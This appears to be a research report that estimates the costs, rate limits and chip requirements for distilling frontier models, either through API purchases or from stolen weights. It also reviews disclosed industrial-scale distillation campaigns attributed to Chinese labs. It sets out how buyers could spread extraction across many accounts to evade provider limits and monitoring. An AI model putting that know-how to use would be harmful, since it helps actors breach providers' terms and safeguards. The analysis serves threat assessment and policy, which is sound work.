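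For a distillation corpus, whether the provider withholds the reasoning it bills for can matter more than the list price. Suppose an 8,000-token reply consists of 7,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. At $40 per million tokens, the buyer pays 32 cents and, if the reasoning is withheld, receives text worth 4 cents. For the small reference corpus, the builder would pay for 8 billion output tokens and receive 1 billion. Keeping one reply in eight would then leave 125 million tokens, compared with 1 billion if the reasoning were included, and raise the cost per million kept tokens from $328 to $2,624. A summary of the reasoning adds some text, but it doesn't reproduce the teacher's original reasoning.

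### Pricing the three reference corpora

The bill for a set of requests is

C = N_in · p_in + N_out · p_out,

where N_in and N_out are millions of input and output tokens and p_in and p_out are the prices per million. OpenAI describes its charges in the same way, with cached input as a third category at its own rate. For Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra at list price, without caching, the three corpora come to:

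- Small: 1,000 × $8 + 8,000 × $40 = $8,000 + $320,000 = $328,000
- Medium: 750,000 × $8 + 300,000 × $40 = $6 million + $12 million = $18 million
- Large: 1,000,000 × $8 + 1,000,000 × $40 = $8 million + $40 million = $48 million

| Reference corpus | Fable 5.2 or Astra, list | Fable 5.2 or Astra, batch | Opus 5.5 or Carbon, list | Opus 5.5 or Carbon, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $328,000 | $164,000 | $164,000 | $82,000 |
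| Medium | $18 million | $9 million | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| Large | $48 million | $24 million | $24 million | $12 million |

The dataset bought from Claude Opus 5 cost 13 cents an example. An exchange in the small corpus costs 16 cents from Opus 5.5 at list price. The closeness of the two prices suggests that the small figure is about right.

Output makes up 98% of the small corpus's bill, so the cost is nearly proportional to the average length of the replies. If they averaged 4,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the total at list price would fall to $168,000.

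The $48 million price for the large corpus is somewhat artificial, since rewriting web text doesn't need a leading model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would write it in batch mode for $125,000 + $750,000 = $875,000, less than a fiftieth as much. A builder would pay tens of millions only for text that needed a leading model.

Falling API prices have also reduced the cost of buying the data. The small corpus would cost $615,000 from the older Claude Opus 4.1, for which Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. That is nearly four times its price from Opus 5.5.

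### Agents and the cost of repeated context

Because an agent's software normally resends the earlier text at every step, input grows much faster than the job itself. Take a job of 30 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens of new material, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and the model replies with 300 tokens. The finished record is 39,000 tokens long, about the average for the Nvidia agent collection that Singhal and colleagues described. The first request carries 1,000 tokens, the second 2,300, the third 3,600, and so on. For n steps, with a new tokens and b tokens of reply at each step, total input is

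a · n(n + 1)/2 + b · n(n − 1)/2,

which for this job comes to 465,000 + 130,500 = 595,500 tokens. The model writes only 9,000. A job with twice as many steps needs about four times as much input.

Without caching, Opus 5.5 would charge $2.38 for the input and $0.18 for the output, or $2.56 in all. With caching, each request pays the full rate or more only for what is new. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, and 5% of the input price to read it back on Opus 5.5. The job then costs:

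- 556,800 tokens read from the cache at $0.20 per million: $0.11
- 38,700 tokens written to the cache at $5 per million: $0.19
- 9,000 output tokens at $20 per million: $0.18

That is 48 cents, less than a fifth of the uncached price. The saving shrinks if a command takes longer than five minutes to run, because the stored text expires and the customer pays to store it again. Anthropic offers one-hour storage at twice the input price.

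If the medium reference corpus consisted only of steps in such jobs, it would cost $12.8 million without caching and $2.4 million with it. The mix assumed for the corpus would cost $9 million from the same model. So outsiders can infer very little about what the buyer paid from a provider's report of 150 million exchanges.

Batch discounts help less with agents. Each step needs the reply to the previous one, so a 30-step job has to wait in the queue 30 times, which makes it very slow. Anthropic gives no batch discount on the agents it hosts because their sessions are interactive. The batch prices for the medium corpus are therefore realistic for single questions but optimistic for agent work.

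According to TrustList, a GPT-6.2 Astra request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal rate for all its input and 1.5 times the normal rate for its output. Recent Claude models have no such surcharge up to a million tokens. The job above stays far below both figures.

### How long one account would take

The usage limits below come from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits*. They cover Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the lowest standard paid tier and the highest one available without a special arrangement.

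| Limit | Anthropic, lowest | Anthropic, highest | OpenAI, lowest | OpenAI, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per month | $500 | $200,000 | $500 | $200,000 |
| Requests per minute | 4,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Input tokens per minute | 500,000 | 4 million | 1 million, with output | 40 million, with output |
| Output tokens per minute | 100,000 | 800,000 | included above | included above |

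New Anthropic customers may start below the lowest tier while they build a history. Anthropic assigns tiers automatically and states that no deposit or purchase moves a customer up. OpenAI raises the tier as an account's total purchases grow.

If an account works at full speed around the clock, the time in days is

T = max( N_in / 1,440r_in , N_out / 1,440r_out , 30C / S ).

r_in and r_out are the millions of input and output tokens allowed per minute, 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day, C is the bill and S is the monthly spending limit. For OpenAI, a single term with the combined token count replaces the first two terms. The last term spreads the monthly spending limit evenly over the month. The request limit never matters for the two corpora with a fixed number of exchanges.

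At the output limit, buying the small corpus from Fable 5.2 would take 8,000 / (1,440 × 0.8) = 6.9 days. The spending limit extends this to 30 × 328,000 / 200,000 = 49 days. The spending limit also determines the time in every row of the next table, which assumes a top-tier account.

| Reference corpus | Days by speed, Fable 5.2 | Days by speed, Astra | Days by spending, list | Days by spending, batch |
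|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 | 0.2 | 49 | 25 |
| Medium | 260 | 18 | 2,700 | 1,350 |
| Large | 868 | 35 | 7,200 | 3,600 |

The speed columns apply to ordinary requests, since batches have their own limits. Anthropic lets a top-tier account keep 500,000 batch requests in the queue, so the small corpus would fill the queue twice. OpenAI limits queued input tokens instead. Its page on the preceding model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a top-tier limit of 15 billion tokens. The small corpus would fit within that limit, while the medium one would fill the queue fifty times.

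The spending limits restrict volume more than the speed limits do. A top-tier Anthropic account that used its full output allowance on Fable 5.2 would generate 1.15 billion tokens a day for about $46,000 and reach its spending limit before the end of the fifth day. An OpenAI account running at maximum speed, with the small corpus's mix of input and output, would reach its monthly limit of $200,000 in under two and a half hours.

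Both companies also restrict sudden growth in traffic. Anthropic caps an account's traffic at its recent peak plus a fixed amount. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that traffic above a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an account takes about two and a half hours to go from one million to forty million tokens a minute, so the limit hardly affects a job lasting weeks.

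When prices fall, a customer can buy more tokens under the same dollar limit. A budget of $200,000 bought 4 billion output tokens at $50 per million, the old price of Anthropic's top model. It now buys 5 billion from Fable 5.2, 10 billion from Opus 5.5 and 20 billion from Opus 5.5 in batch mode. To limit how much model output one customer can collect, a provider would have to lower the dollar cap with each price cut or set a monthly cap in tokens.

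### What it takes to finish in 30 days

To finish in 30 days, a builder would need at least C/S accounts, rounded up. The speed limits would require fewer, about 9 Fable accounts for the medium corpus and 29 for the large one.

| Reference corpus | Top-tier accounts, list | Top-tier accounts, batch | $500 accounts, list | $500 accounts, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 1 | 656 | 328 |
| Medium | 90 | 45 | 36,000 | 18,000 |
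| Large | 240 | 120 | 96,000 | 48,000 |

These figures are for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5 costs half as much, so a buyer could get the small corpus at list price within a month with one top-tier account, or the medium one with 45.

A company with an established account and a budget of $164,000 could therefore buy the small corpus from Anthropic's or OpenAI's best public model in under a month. It would need no unusual access, because its monthly bill would stay within the standard limits.

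For a top model, each of the other two corpora is at least 45 times larger than what a single standard account can buy in a month. Adding staff or API keys doesn't raise the limit, because Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits for the whole organisation. One way past the limit is to ask the provider for more capacity. Anthropic has a custom tier with no monthly cap, in which customers arrange their limits with an account team, and OpenAI sells reserved capacity to large customers. The provider then has a contract with a named buyer and knows roughly how much that buyer intends to use.

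Paying more under such a contract doesn't remove either company's ban on using outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic offers custom terms to enterprise customers, so a builder training a competitor could ask for permission. Without permission, the builder would be identifying itself to the company whose contract it was breaking.

A buyer can instead spread the work over many accounts. A provider can easily list ninety accounts that each spend $200,000 in the same month. If the buyer uses 36,000 small accounts, they still have to share a purpose, a budget and a supply of prompts, and the provider can look for those similarities. Anthropic also has the text to examine, because by default it requires customers of its Fable models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring. Customers who qualify for zero retention are exempt until Anthropic can run automated monitoring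 on records in the customers' own systems.

### Costs missing from the price list

Large customers may pay less than list price. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and Google offers discounts based on usage. Neither company publishes the amounts. A 30% discount would cut the price of the medium corpus from $18 million to $12.6 million, but the customer would have to talk to the sales team to get it.

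Subscriptions are harder to compare because plans such as Claude Max charge a fixed monthly fee for use within certain limits, so the price per token falls as subscribers use more. Heavy users could pay far less per token than API customers. Resale proxies set their own prices, which may differ from the provider's.

Some requests don't produce the teacher's answer. Anthropic's safeguards send many Fable 5.2 queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Finout, which sells cost-tracking software, reports that a filter for suspected distillation did the same on the earlier Fable 5. The weaker Opus 4.8 answered the request, the customer paid Opus 4.8 rates, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. All the filters together affected fewer than 5% of sessions across all customers, but the share could be much higher for someone who was distilling. The builder loses little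 money, but has to either discard the weaker model's answers or keep a dataset that mixes answers from two models.

Google Cloud usually charges only for successful responses, but it can bill for Gemini 4 completions longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out. Long reasoning and agent tasks are the most likely to incur this charge.

The price list also leaves out the work of preparing prompts and checking replies. A model can do some of the checking. Suppose Opus 5.5 reads every prompt and full reply in the small corpus in batch mode and writes a 100-token verdict on each. Reading 9 billion tokens would cost $18,000 and writing 100 million would cost $1,000, which together add about 12% to the batch price of generating the corpus with Fable 5.2. Choosing the questions is harder to price, because finding out which ones teach the student model anything takes both subject experts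 and trial training runs.

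## Speed measurements: the cost and time of generating the data from the weights

Generating the small reference corpus from a model as cheap to run as DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1,270 hours of accelerator time, or roughly $5,000 at November 2026 rental prices. A leading closed model probably costs more to run. Even if it costs ten times as much, someone with its weights could generate any of the three corpora for less than half the batch price of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. That advantage can disappear if they pay high rental prices, lack good software or leave chips idle.

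### How a model reads and writes

A language model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so prompt processing speed depends mainly on how fast the accelerator can do arithmetic. The model has to generate the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step the accelerator fetches weights from its memory again, and memory speed usually limits generation speed.

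Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs a public benchmark of serving speed, estimates in *InferenceX Articles* that the model needs only about 21 gigabytes of weights for each token when they are stored in four-bit form. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators can read 64 terabytes a second from memory, so in theory it could generate about 3,000 tokens a second for a single request. Real systems are much slower.

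Servers get much more out of each fetch by working on many replies together, in a batch. Let B be the number of replies in the batch, W the bytes of weights fetched at each step, K the bytes of stored context for each reply, and M the bytes that memory delivers per second. The server can then write at most

B · M / (W + B · K)

tokens per second. In a small batch W dominates, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the output. In a large one B · K dominates, and the rate levels off near M/K. (In a mixture of experts W also grows with the batch, because different replies need different experts.) Long prompts increase K, so they slow down the writing as well as adding to the reading. The batch also has to fit in memory alongside the weights.

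A model's total size is a poor guide to its running cost. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark that counts output tokens, NVIDIA reported 9,821 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture of experts with about 670 billion parameters, and 271 for Llama 3.1 405B on the same type of chip. Llama is smaller but uses all its weights for every token, while DeepSeek-R1 uses only a fraction of its own. The two tests use different prompts, so the models' designs don't explain the whole gap.

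### Why generation is cheaper when nobody is waiting

A larger batch makes each user wait longer for each token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis measured, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. Someone building a corpus doesn't care whether a reply takes ten seconds or ten minutes, so they can use the largest batch that fits. They can also keep prompts queued at all hours, whereas a live service needs spare chips for its busiest periods.

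MLPerf measures this difference. Its offline test supplies all the prompts at the start, while its server test sends them over time and sets limits on delay. The table gives NVIDIA's results for DeepSeek-R1 in tokens per second per chip.

| System | Date | Offline | Server | Offline gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | September 2025 | 1,253 | 556 | 2.3 times |
| GB200 | September 2025 | 4,024 | 2,327 | 1.7 times |
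| GB300 | September 2025 | 5,842 | 2,907 | 2.0 times |
| GB300 | April 2026 | 9,821 | 8,064 | 1.2 times |

MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, did not verify the H200 figures. In the GB300 rows, better software sped up live service more than offline work, so the offline advantage shrank. That advantage was larger when NVIDIA linked 288 GB300 chips, which generated 2.49 million tokens a second offline and 1.56 million in the server test.

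### DeepSeek's day of production

Benchmarks run under ideal conditions, but DeepSeek published figures from a working service in 2025. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. The Decoder reported that this cost $87,072 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Dividing the full cost by the number of output tokens gives 52 cents per million.

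An average server processed 73,700 input tokens a second or generated 14,800 output tokens. At those rates, the day's input would need about 95 servers and the output about 131, almost exactly the total DeepSeek used. The rates are therefore averages over all the hardware in service, including its slow periods.

Each chip writes 1,850 tokens a second. The reading rate needs a correction because DeepSeek had already processed and stored 56% of the input. If that stored text took no time, each chip read new text at about 4,000 tokens a second.

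These speeds apply fairly well to the reference corpora because the context lengths are similar. DeepSeek's models generated each token with an average of 4,989 tokens already in context. The average would be about 5,000 in the small corpus, which has prompts of 1,000 tokens and replies of 8,000, and about 6,000 in the medium one. DeepSeek was also serving live users at 20 to 22 tokens per second each, so an offline job on the same chips could probably reach a somewhat higher total throughput.

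### Newer chips and larger models

The GB300's 9,821 tokens a second is more than five times the H800's production rate, although the MLPerf test uses its own prompts and has no periods of low demand. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September 2026 round, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Someone who has stolen weights but can get only older chips can still generate the corpus, but pays more per token. SemiAnalysis found that a B300 did twelve times as much work per dollar as an H100 when running agent tasks on one large Qwen model.

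SemiAnalysis also tests larger open models in its InferenceX benchmark, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model released in April 2026 and updated in August. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports that, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, a B200 processed up to 2,742 tokens a second while serving each user at 75 tokens a second. That total includes the prompt, so only about 305 of the tokens processed each second were output. At 200 tokens a second for each user, the total fell to 208 tokens a second and the cost per token rose thirteenfold.

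SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports a much higher figure for agents, 71,955 tokens a second per chip on recorded coding sessions, at 50 tokens a second for each user. Nearly all of those 71,955 tokens are earlier parts of the session that the system reads back from its cache, so the figure is a poor measure of how fast the chip writes.

The same test gives an idea of how much running costs vary between large models. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, processed 6,083 tokens a second on a B300 at that speed, according to Morph's *InferenceX, explained*. V4 Pro was twelve times as fast, but only twice as fast at 100 tokens a second for each user. K3 has less than twice as many parameters as V4 Pro, so even if a closed model's size were known, its running cost could still fall within a wide range.

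### What accelerators cost to rent

Published GPU rental prices differ, partly because some sources use advertised prices and others use actual or implied ones. The table compares Sarı's median on-demand prices for November 2026, from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, with the 28 November figures in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Accelerator | Sarı, advertised median per hour | EconoTimes, implied price per hour |
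|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.92 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.61 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.99 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $9.32 | $10.85 |

Advertised rents can overstate what customers pay. In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour but were advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers who commit for longer also pay less. The median reserved price for a B300 was $5.02. For recent chips, Sarı found a typical discount of 46% on spot capacity, which the owner can take back at any time. Spot capacity suits corpus generation because an interruption loses only the unfinished replies.

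SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a very large cloud company $2.26 an hour to own and run, about a quarter of the on-demand rental price.

### Pricing the reference corpora

The accelerator-hours and cost of a corpus are

H = N_in / (3,600 · r_in) + N_out / (3,600 · r_out), and C = H · p,

where N_in and N_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, r_in and r_out are the tokens one chip reads and writes per second, and p is the price of a chip-hour. DeepSeek's disclosure gives separate rates for reading and writing, which most benchmarks don't. With 4,000 tokens a second for reading, 1,850 for writing and the H100 rent of $3.92, the three corpora come to:

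- Small: 69 + 1,201 = 1,270 hours, or about $5,000
- Medium: 52,083 + 45,045 = 97,128 hours, or about $380,000
- Large: 69,444 + 150,150 = 219,594 hours, or about $860,000

These figures assume no caching. At the GB300's MLPerf speed and the B300's rental price, generating the small corpus would take 226 chip-hours and cost about $2,100. A rack of 72 chips would finish in just over three hours.

The developers of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't disclose the models' sizes or running costs, so the second estimate below assumes a teacher that costs ten times as much per token as DeepSeek-R1. Ten is a guess, but it doesn't especially favor generating the data locally. DeepInfra, a company that sells access to open models, charges $1.30 per million input tokens and $2.60 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At those prices the small corpus would cost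 $22,100, less than half the $50,000 estimated for the assumed teacher. So unless DeepInfra sells at a loss, the assumed teacher costs at least twice as much to run as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The two routes side by side

The API columns below are for one top-tier account paying the batch price of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The local columns are for 512 H100s (64 servers with eight GPUs each) running around the clock.

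| Reference corpus | API cost | API time | Local cost, DeepSeek-R1 | Local time, DeepSeek-R1 | Local cost, ten times costlier | Local time, ten times costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $164,000 | 25 days | $5,000 | 2.5 hours | $50,000 | 1 day |
| Medium | $9 million | 1,350 days | $380,000 | 8 days | $3.8 million | 79 days |
| Large | $24 million | 3,600 days | $860,000 | 18 days | $8.6 million | 179 days |

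A builder on either route can save time by adding capacity, but adding enough to finish the medium corpus in 30 days would be conspicuous or difficult. An API customer would need 45 top-tier accounts or a special contract, and someone running the costlier teacher from its weights would need about 1,350 H100s.

Generating the data from the teacher's weights would cost as much as using the API only if the teacher were 24 to 33 times as expensive to run as DeepSeek-R1, depending on the corpus. To match the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which is half the price of that API, the teacher would have to be 12 to 16 times as expensive.

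Hidden reasoning widens the cost gap between using an API and running the weights. In the earlier example, where the provider withholds seven-eighths of each reply and the builder keeps one reply in eight, the small corpus costs an API customer $1,312 per million kept tokens at the batch price. A builder who has the weights pays $50, even with the more expensive teacher, and also gets the reasoning, which matters more than any difference in rent if the builder wants reasoning traces.

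### When the API is cheaper

For an open model, using a paid API and running the weights cost similar amounts. DeepInfra would charge 1.3 cents for a request to DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. On a rented B200 at the InferenceX speed, the same request takes 3.3 seconds of chip time, which costs 0.73 cents. The API is cheaper if the chip is busy less than 56% of the time. DeepInfra can't charge much more than its costs because competitors sell the same model.

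The much wider gap in the main table must therefore come from the high prices of closed models, and an outsider can't tell how much of that price is profit and how much is the cost of running a bigger model. Suppose the provider charges m times its own running cost. The holder of stolen weights pays ρ times as much as the provider for each chip-hour, needs s times as many chip-hours for the same work because of worse software, and keeps the chips busy for a share u of the time. The local route costs less only if

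m > ρ · s / u.

A thief who rents B300s on demand pays about four times the owner's cost. If their software is half as efficient as the provider's and the chips are in use 80% of the time, stealing the weights saves money only if the provider charges more than 10 times its own costs. With reserved chips and software nearly as good as the provider's, that threshold falls to about 3 or 4 times. DeepSeek could have earned $562,027, or 6.5 times its assumed chip costs, in one day of production if it had billed every token at R1's prices. A well-equipped company could therefore expect to save money by running a leading model itself, but a small group renting chips at short notice might not.

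It is also unclear whether agent work is cheaper to buy through an API or to generate from a model's own weights. The 30-step job priced earlier costs 48 cents from Opus 5.5 with caching. At the InferenceX speeds for 50 tokens a second per user, the same job would take 8 seconds of B300 time with V4 Pro, or about 2 cents, and 99 seconds with Kimi K3, or 26 cents. But the recorded sessions in that benchmark have a median input of 140,000 tokens, almost all of it cached, while about 8% of the tokens in the 30-step job are new. The real costs of running the models could therefore be several times higher, in which case a model like K3 would cost more to run than Opus 5.5 costs through the API.

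Stealing a leading model to generate the large corpus makes little financial sense. Generating it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would cost $875,000, about the same as running DeepSeek-R1 and a tenth of the cost of running the assumed larger teacher.

### The smallest cluster that can hold the model

Rent per token is misleading for small jobs, because the whole model has to fit in memory before it can generate any tokens. A three-terabyte weights file needs at least 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each, 16 GB200 chips with 192 gigabytes each, or 11 GB300 chips with 288 gigabytes each. The 16 GB200 chips would have only 72 gigabytes left in total to store the context of every reply in progress. That is too little for a large batch, so a practical system needs more chips.

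Two servers with eight B300s each would hold the file and leave about 1.6 terabytes free. Renting them on demand costs about $107,000 a month. Someone who spends that month getting the model to work and then generates only the small corpus has paid more than the $82,000 that corpus would cost through Opus 5.5 in batch mode.

More memory also makes generation more efficient. When SemiAnalysis tested V4 Pro, the GB300's extra memory allowed a layout that did not fit on the GB200, and in part of the range it delivered 2.31 times as much output per dollar as the GB200. Older chips may be unable to run the largest models. SemiAnalysis reports that the H100's generation of chips "struggles to serve K3 at all".

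### Serving software

Running a model from its weights requires a program that implements the model's exact design, and a slow program can multiply the cost of each token. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the software for V4 Pro from the day of its release. Two open-source programs ran it well on Nvidia's chips from the start, but on AMD's MI355X each user at first got only one or two tokens a second. AMD's engineers rewrote the software part by part and raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days.

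Software bugs can also corrupt the data. Nvidia's serving program was written for an internal model dimension of 4,096, but in V4 Pro that dimension is 7,168. At first, the program stopped with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that raised the error without fixing the cause, and for more than a week the program ran normally but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found and fixed the bug. Someone building a corpus with such a program could generate billions of useless tokens before noticing.

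Even when software works well, optimizing it further may cut costs substantially. Nvidia says it reduced the cost of running V4 on a GB300 system from about $0.30 to $0.06 per million tokens in about a month through software alone, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Says Blackwell Software Optimizations Cut DeepSeek V4 Token Costs*.

All of this work was for a public model. Chip companies wanted it to run well on their products, and hundreds of outside engineers could read the code and report faults. A thief can't ask for such help with a secret model. If the secret model's design resembles a public one, the thief can adapt existing software. Otherwise, they have to write much of the software themselves or steal the developer's serving code along with the weights.

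Even the developer's code may not help if it targets different hardware. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind serve their models by reading prompts and writing responses on separate machines and spreading the experts over many chips. This requires fast links between machines, which a rented cluster may lack. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, and code written for it won't run on Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis has found that coding agents speed up tuning within familiar designs, although new designs still need human experts.

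### Finding the chips

Accelerators were hard to find in 2026, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10% of B300 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 30% of H100 listings. Many of the other listings had no stock status, so the true shares may be higher. But a listing for one server doesn't mean that 64 servers are available to rent in the same building.

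The small corpus avoids most of this problem. Even with the teacher that needs more compute, generating it takes about 12,700 H100-hours, or 18 chips running for a month, though holding three terabytes of weights in memory would require at least 38 chips. The medium corpus would need over a thousand chips.

### A copy that does not improve

Stolen weights don't improve when the developer releases a better model, so the thief has to steal the new weights to keep up. An API customer can switch to a new model as soon as it is released. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

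API prices fall as well, so a thief who had taken the older Claude Opus 4.1 might now do better buying outputs from Opus 5.5. A copy of a leading model is probably most valuable for distillation in its first months, and the thief may spend part of that time getting it to run.

### Does extraction need advanced chips?

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because doing it at scale "requires access to advanced chips". It concluded that limits on chips restrict illicit distillation as well as ordinary training.

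That is wrong for collecting data through an API, because the provider's chips generate it. A customer who buys the medium corpus from the assumed costlier teacher uses about 970,000 hours of the provider's accelerator time and needs only ordinary computers to send the prompts and save the replies. A laboratory that can't get enough chips therefore has more reason to buy outputs, since doing so gives it the use of the provider's chips.

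Training the student takes far fewer chips than generating the data with the teacher. If an H100 can process 4,000 input tokens a second with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, it could train a student of that size on about 1,300 tokens a second, since training takes about three times the compute per token. At that rate, training on the medium corpus, with one token in three kept, would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or 29 chips for a month. Training needs more memory than processing input and usually more precise arithmetic, so the real number may be several times higher, but it would still be a small fraction of the number used to generate the data.

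Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the process. Building a student capable enough to learn from the outputs takes many chips, and so does reinforcement learning on the tasks a laboratory has collected. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that US chip limits could stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer. Moonshot is one of the laboratories Anthropic accused, and it evidently still needed chips despite its access to Claude's outputs.

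Chip controls do more to limit what a Chinese laboratory could generate from stolen weights than what it could buy through an API, because a laboratory running the weights itself must supply every chip-hour. The chips don't have to be American. Huawei's Ascend 950 ran DeepSeek V4 from the day the model was released, and part of DeepSeek's own API has used Huawei chips since then, according to Shan and colleagues. But DeepSeek had designed the model partly for those chips, and Huawei had prepared the software. A laboratory that stole an American model would have neither advantage.

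## Company and government reports: the campaigns that were caught

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 200 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese companies that it accused of collecting training data without permission. The largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba, had about as many exchanges as the medium reference corpus and would cost around $9 million at the current list price of Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic banned accounts, the traffic moved to other accounts. These disclosures are the best public evidence of how much data unauthorised builders have obtained through APIs, but they include only the exchanges that providers noticed and don't show how much the data improved anyone's model.

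### The disclosed campaigns

In February, Anthropic gave counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 10 June it wrote to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign by Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). In September it published counts for five companies, including a much higher count for Alibaba.

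Google and OpenAI made their own accusations on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time, according to SecurityBrief UK. OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that masked their source, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, as reported in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The table omits OpenAI's accusation because it concerned access more than volume. In April, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the same committee that Elon Musk's company xAI had also accused Chinese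 companies.

| Accused | Disclosure | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | undisclosed | 150,000 | 24,000 for all three companies | New detectors, shared indicators, stricter account checks |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February | undisclosed | 3.4 million | see DeepSeek | see DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | undisclosed | 13 million | see DeepSeek | see DeepSeek |
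| Alibaba | Anthropic, June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | Letter to senators |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | May to July | 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Bans |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day stretch | Disruption, new protection for reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | undisclosed | Disruption, new protection for reasoning |
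| Zhipu | Anthropic, September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day stretch | Disruption |
| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | Disruption |
| "Commercially motivated" actors | Google, February | late 2025 | 100,000 | one session | Recognition in real time |

Most of the exchange counts are minimums. The description of the actors in the last row comes from Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026).

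The two Alibaba rows can't be added together, because both cover 1 May to 5 June. If the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter were spread evenly, about 23 million of them fall in that overlap, and the two rows together cover about 157 million exchanges, not 180 million. On the same assumption, the remaining 128 million exchanges in the other row took place between 6 June and the end of July, at 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the June letter. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic just after the period in the letter, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

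The US government's main report is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the joint advisory of 8 September. The agencies accuse six companies of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic also names five of the six in its disclosures, listing Zhipu as Z.AI, but not StepFun. It also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the six.

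### What the exchanges were for

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges as training data. Xiaomi sent Claude saved conversations between its own models and their users, but didn't show the users Claude's answers. Zhipu had more than 3 million exchanges with Claude in ten days of June, mostly to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its internal infrastructure and research on model design.

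Customers' requests are useful because good prompts are scarce. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered one of its own models free to developers partly to collect their requests, because most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began just as the free trial was ending.

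Forwarding requests also exposed customers' data to Anthropic. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Moonshot's Kimi model internal code and working credentials from several companies. DeepSeek passed on working credentials for a Russian government database. A laboratory with stolen weights could run the same prompts on its own machines without Anthropic seeing them.

### Exchanges per account

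Dividing exchanges by accounts and days gives a rough idea of how busy each account was. Anthropic published enough figures for five such calculations.

| Campaign | Exchanges per day | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
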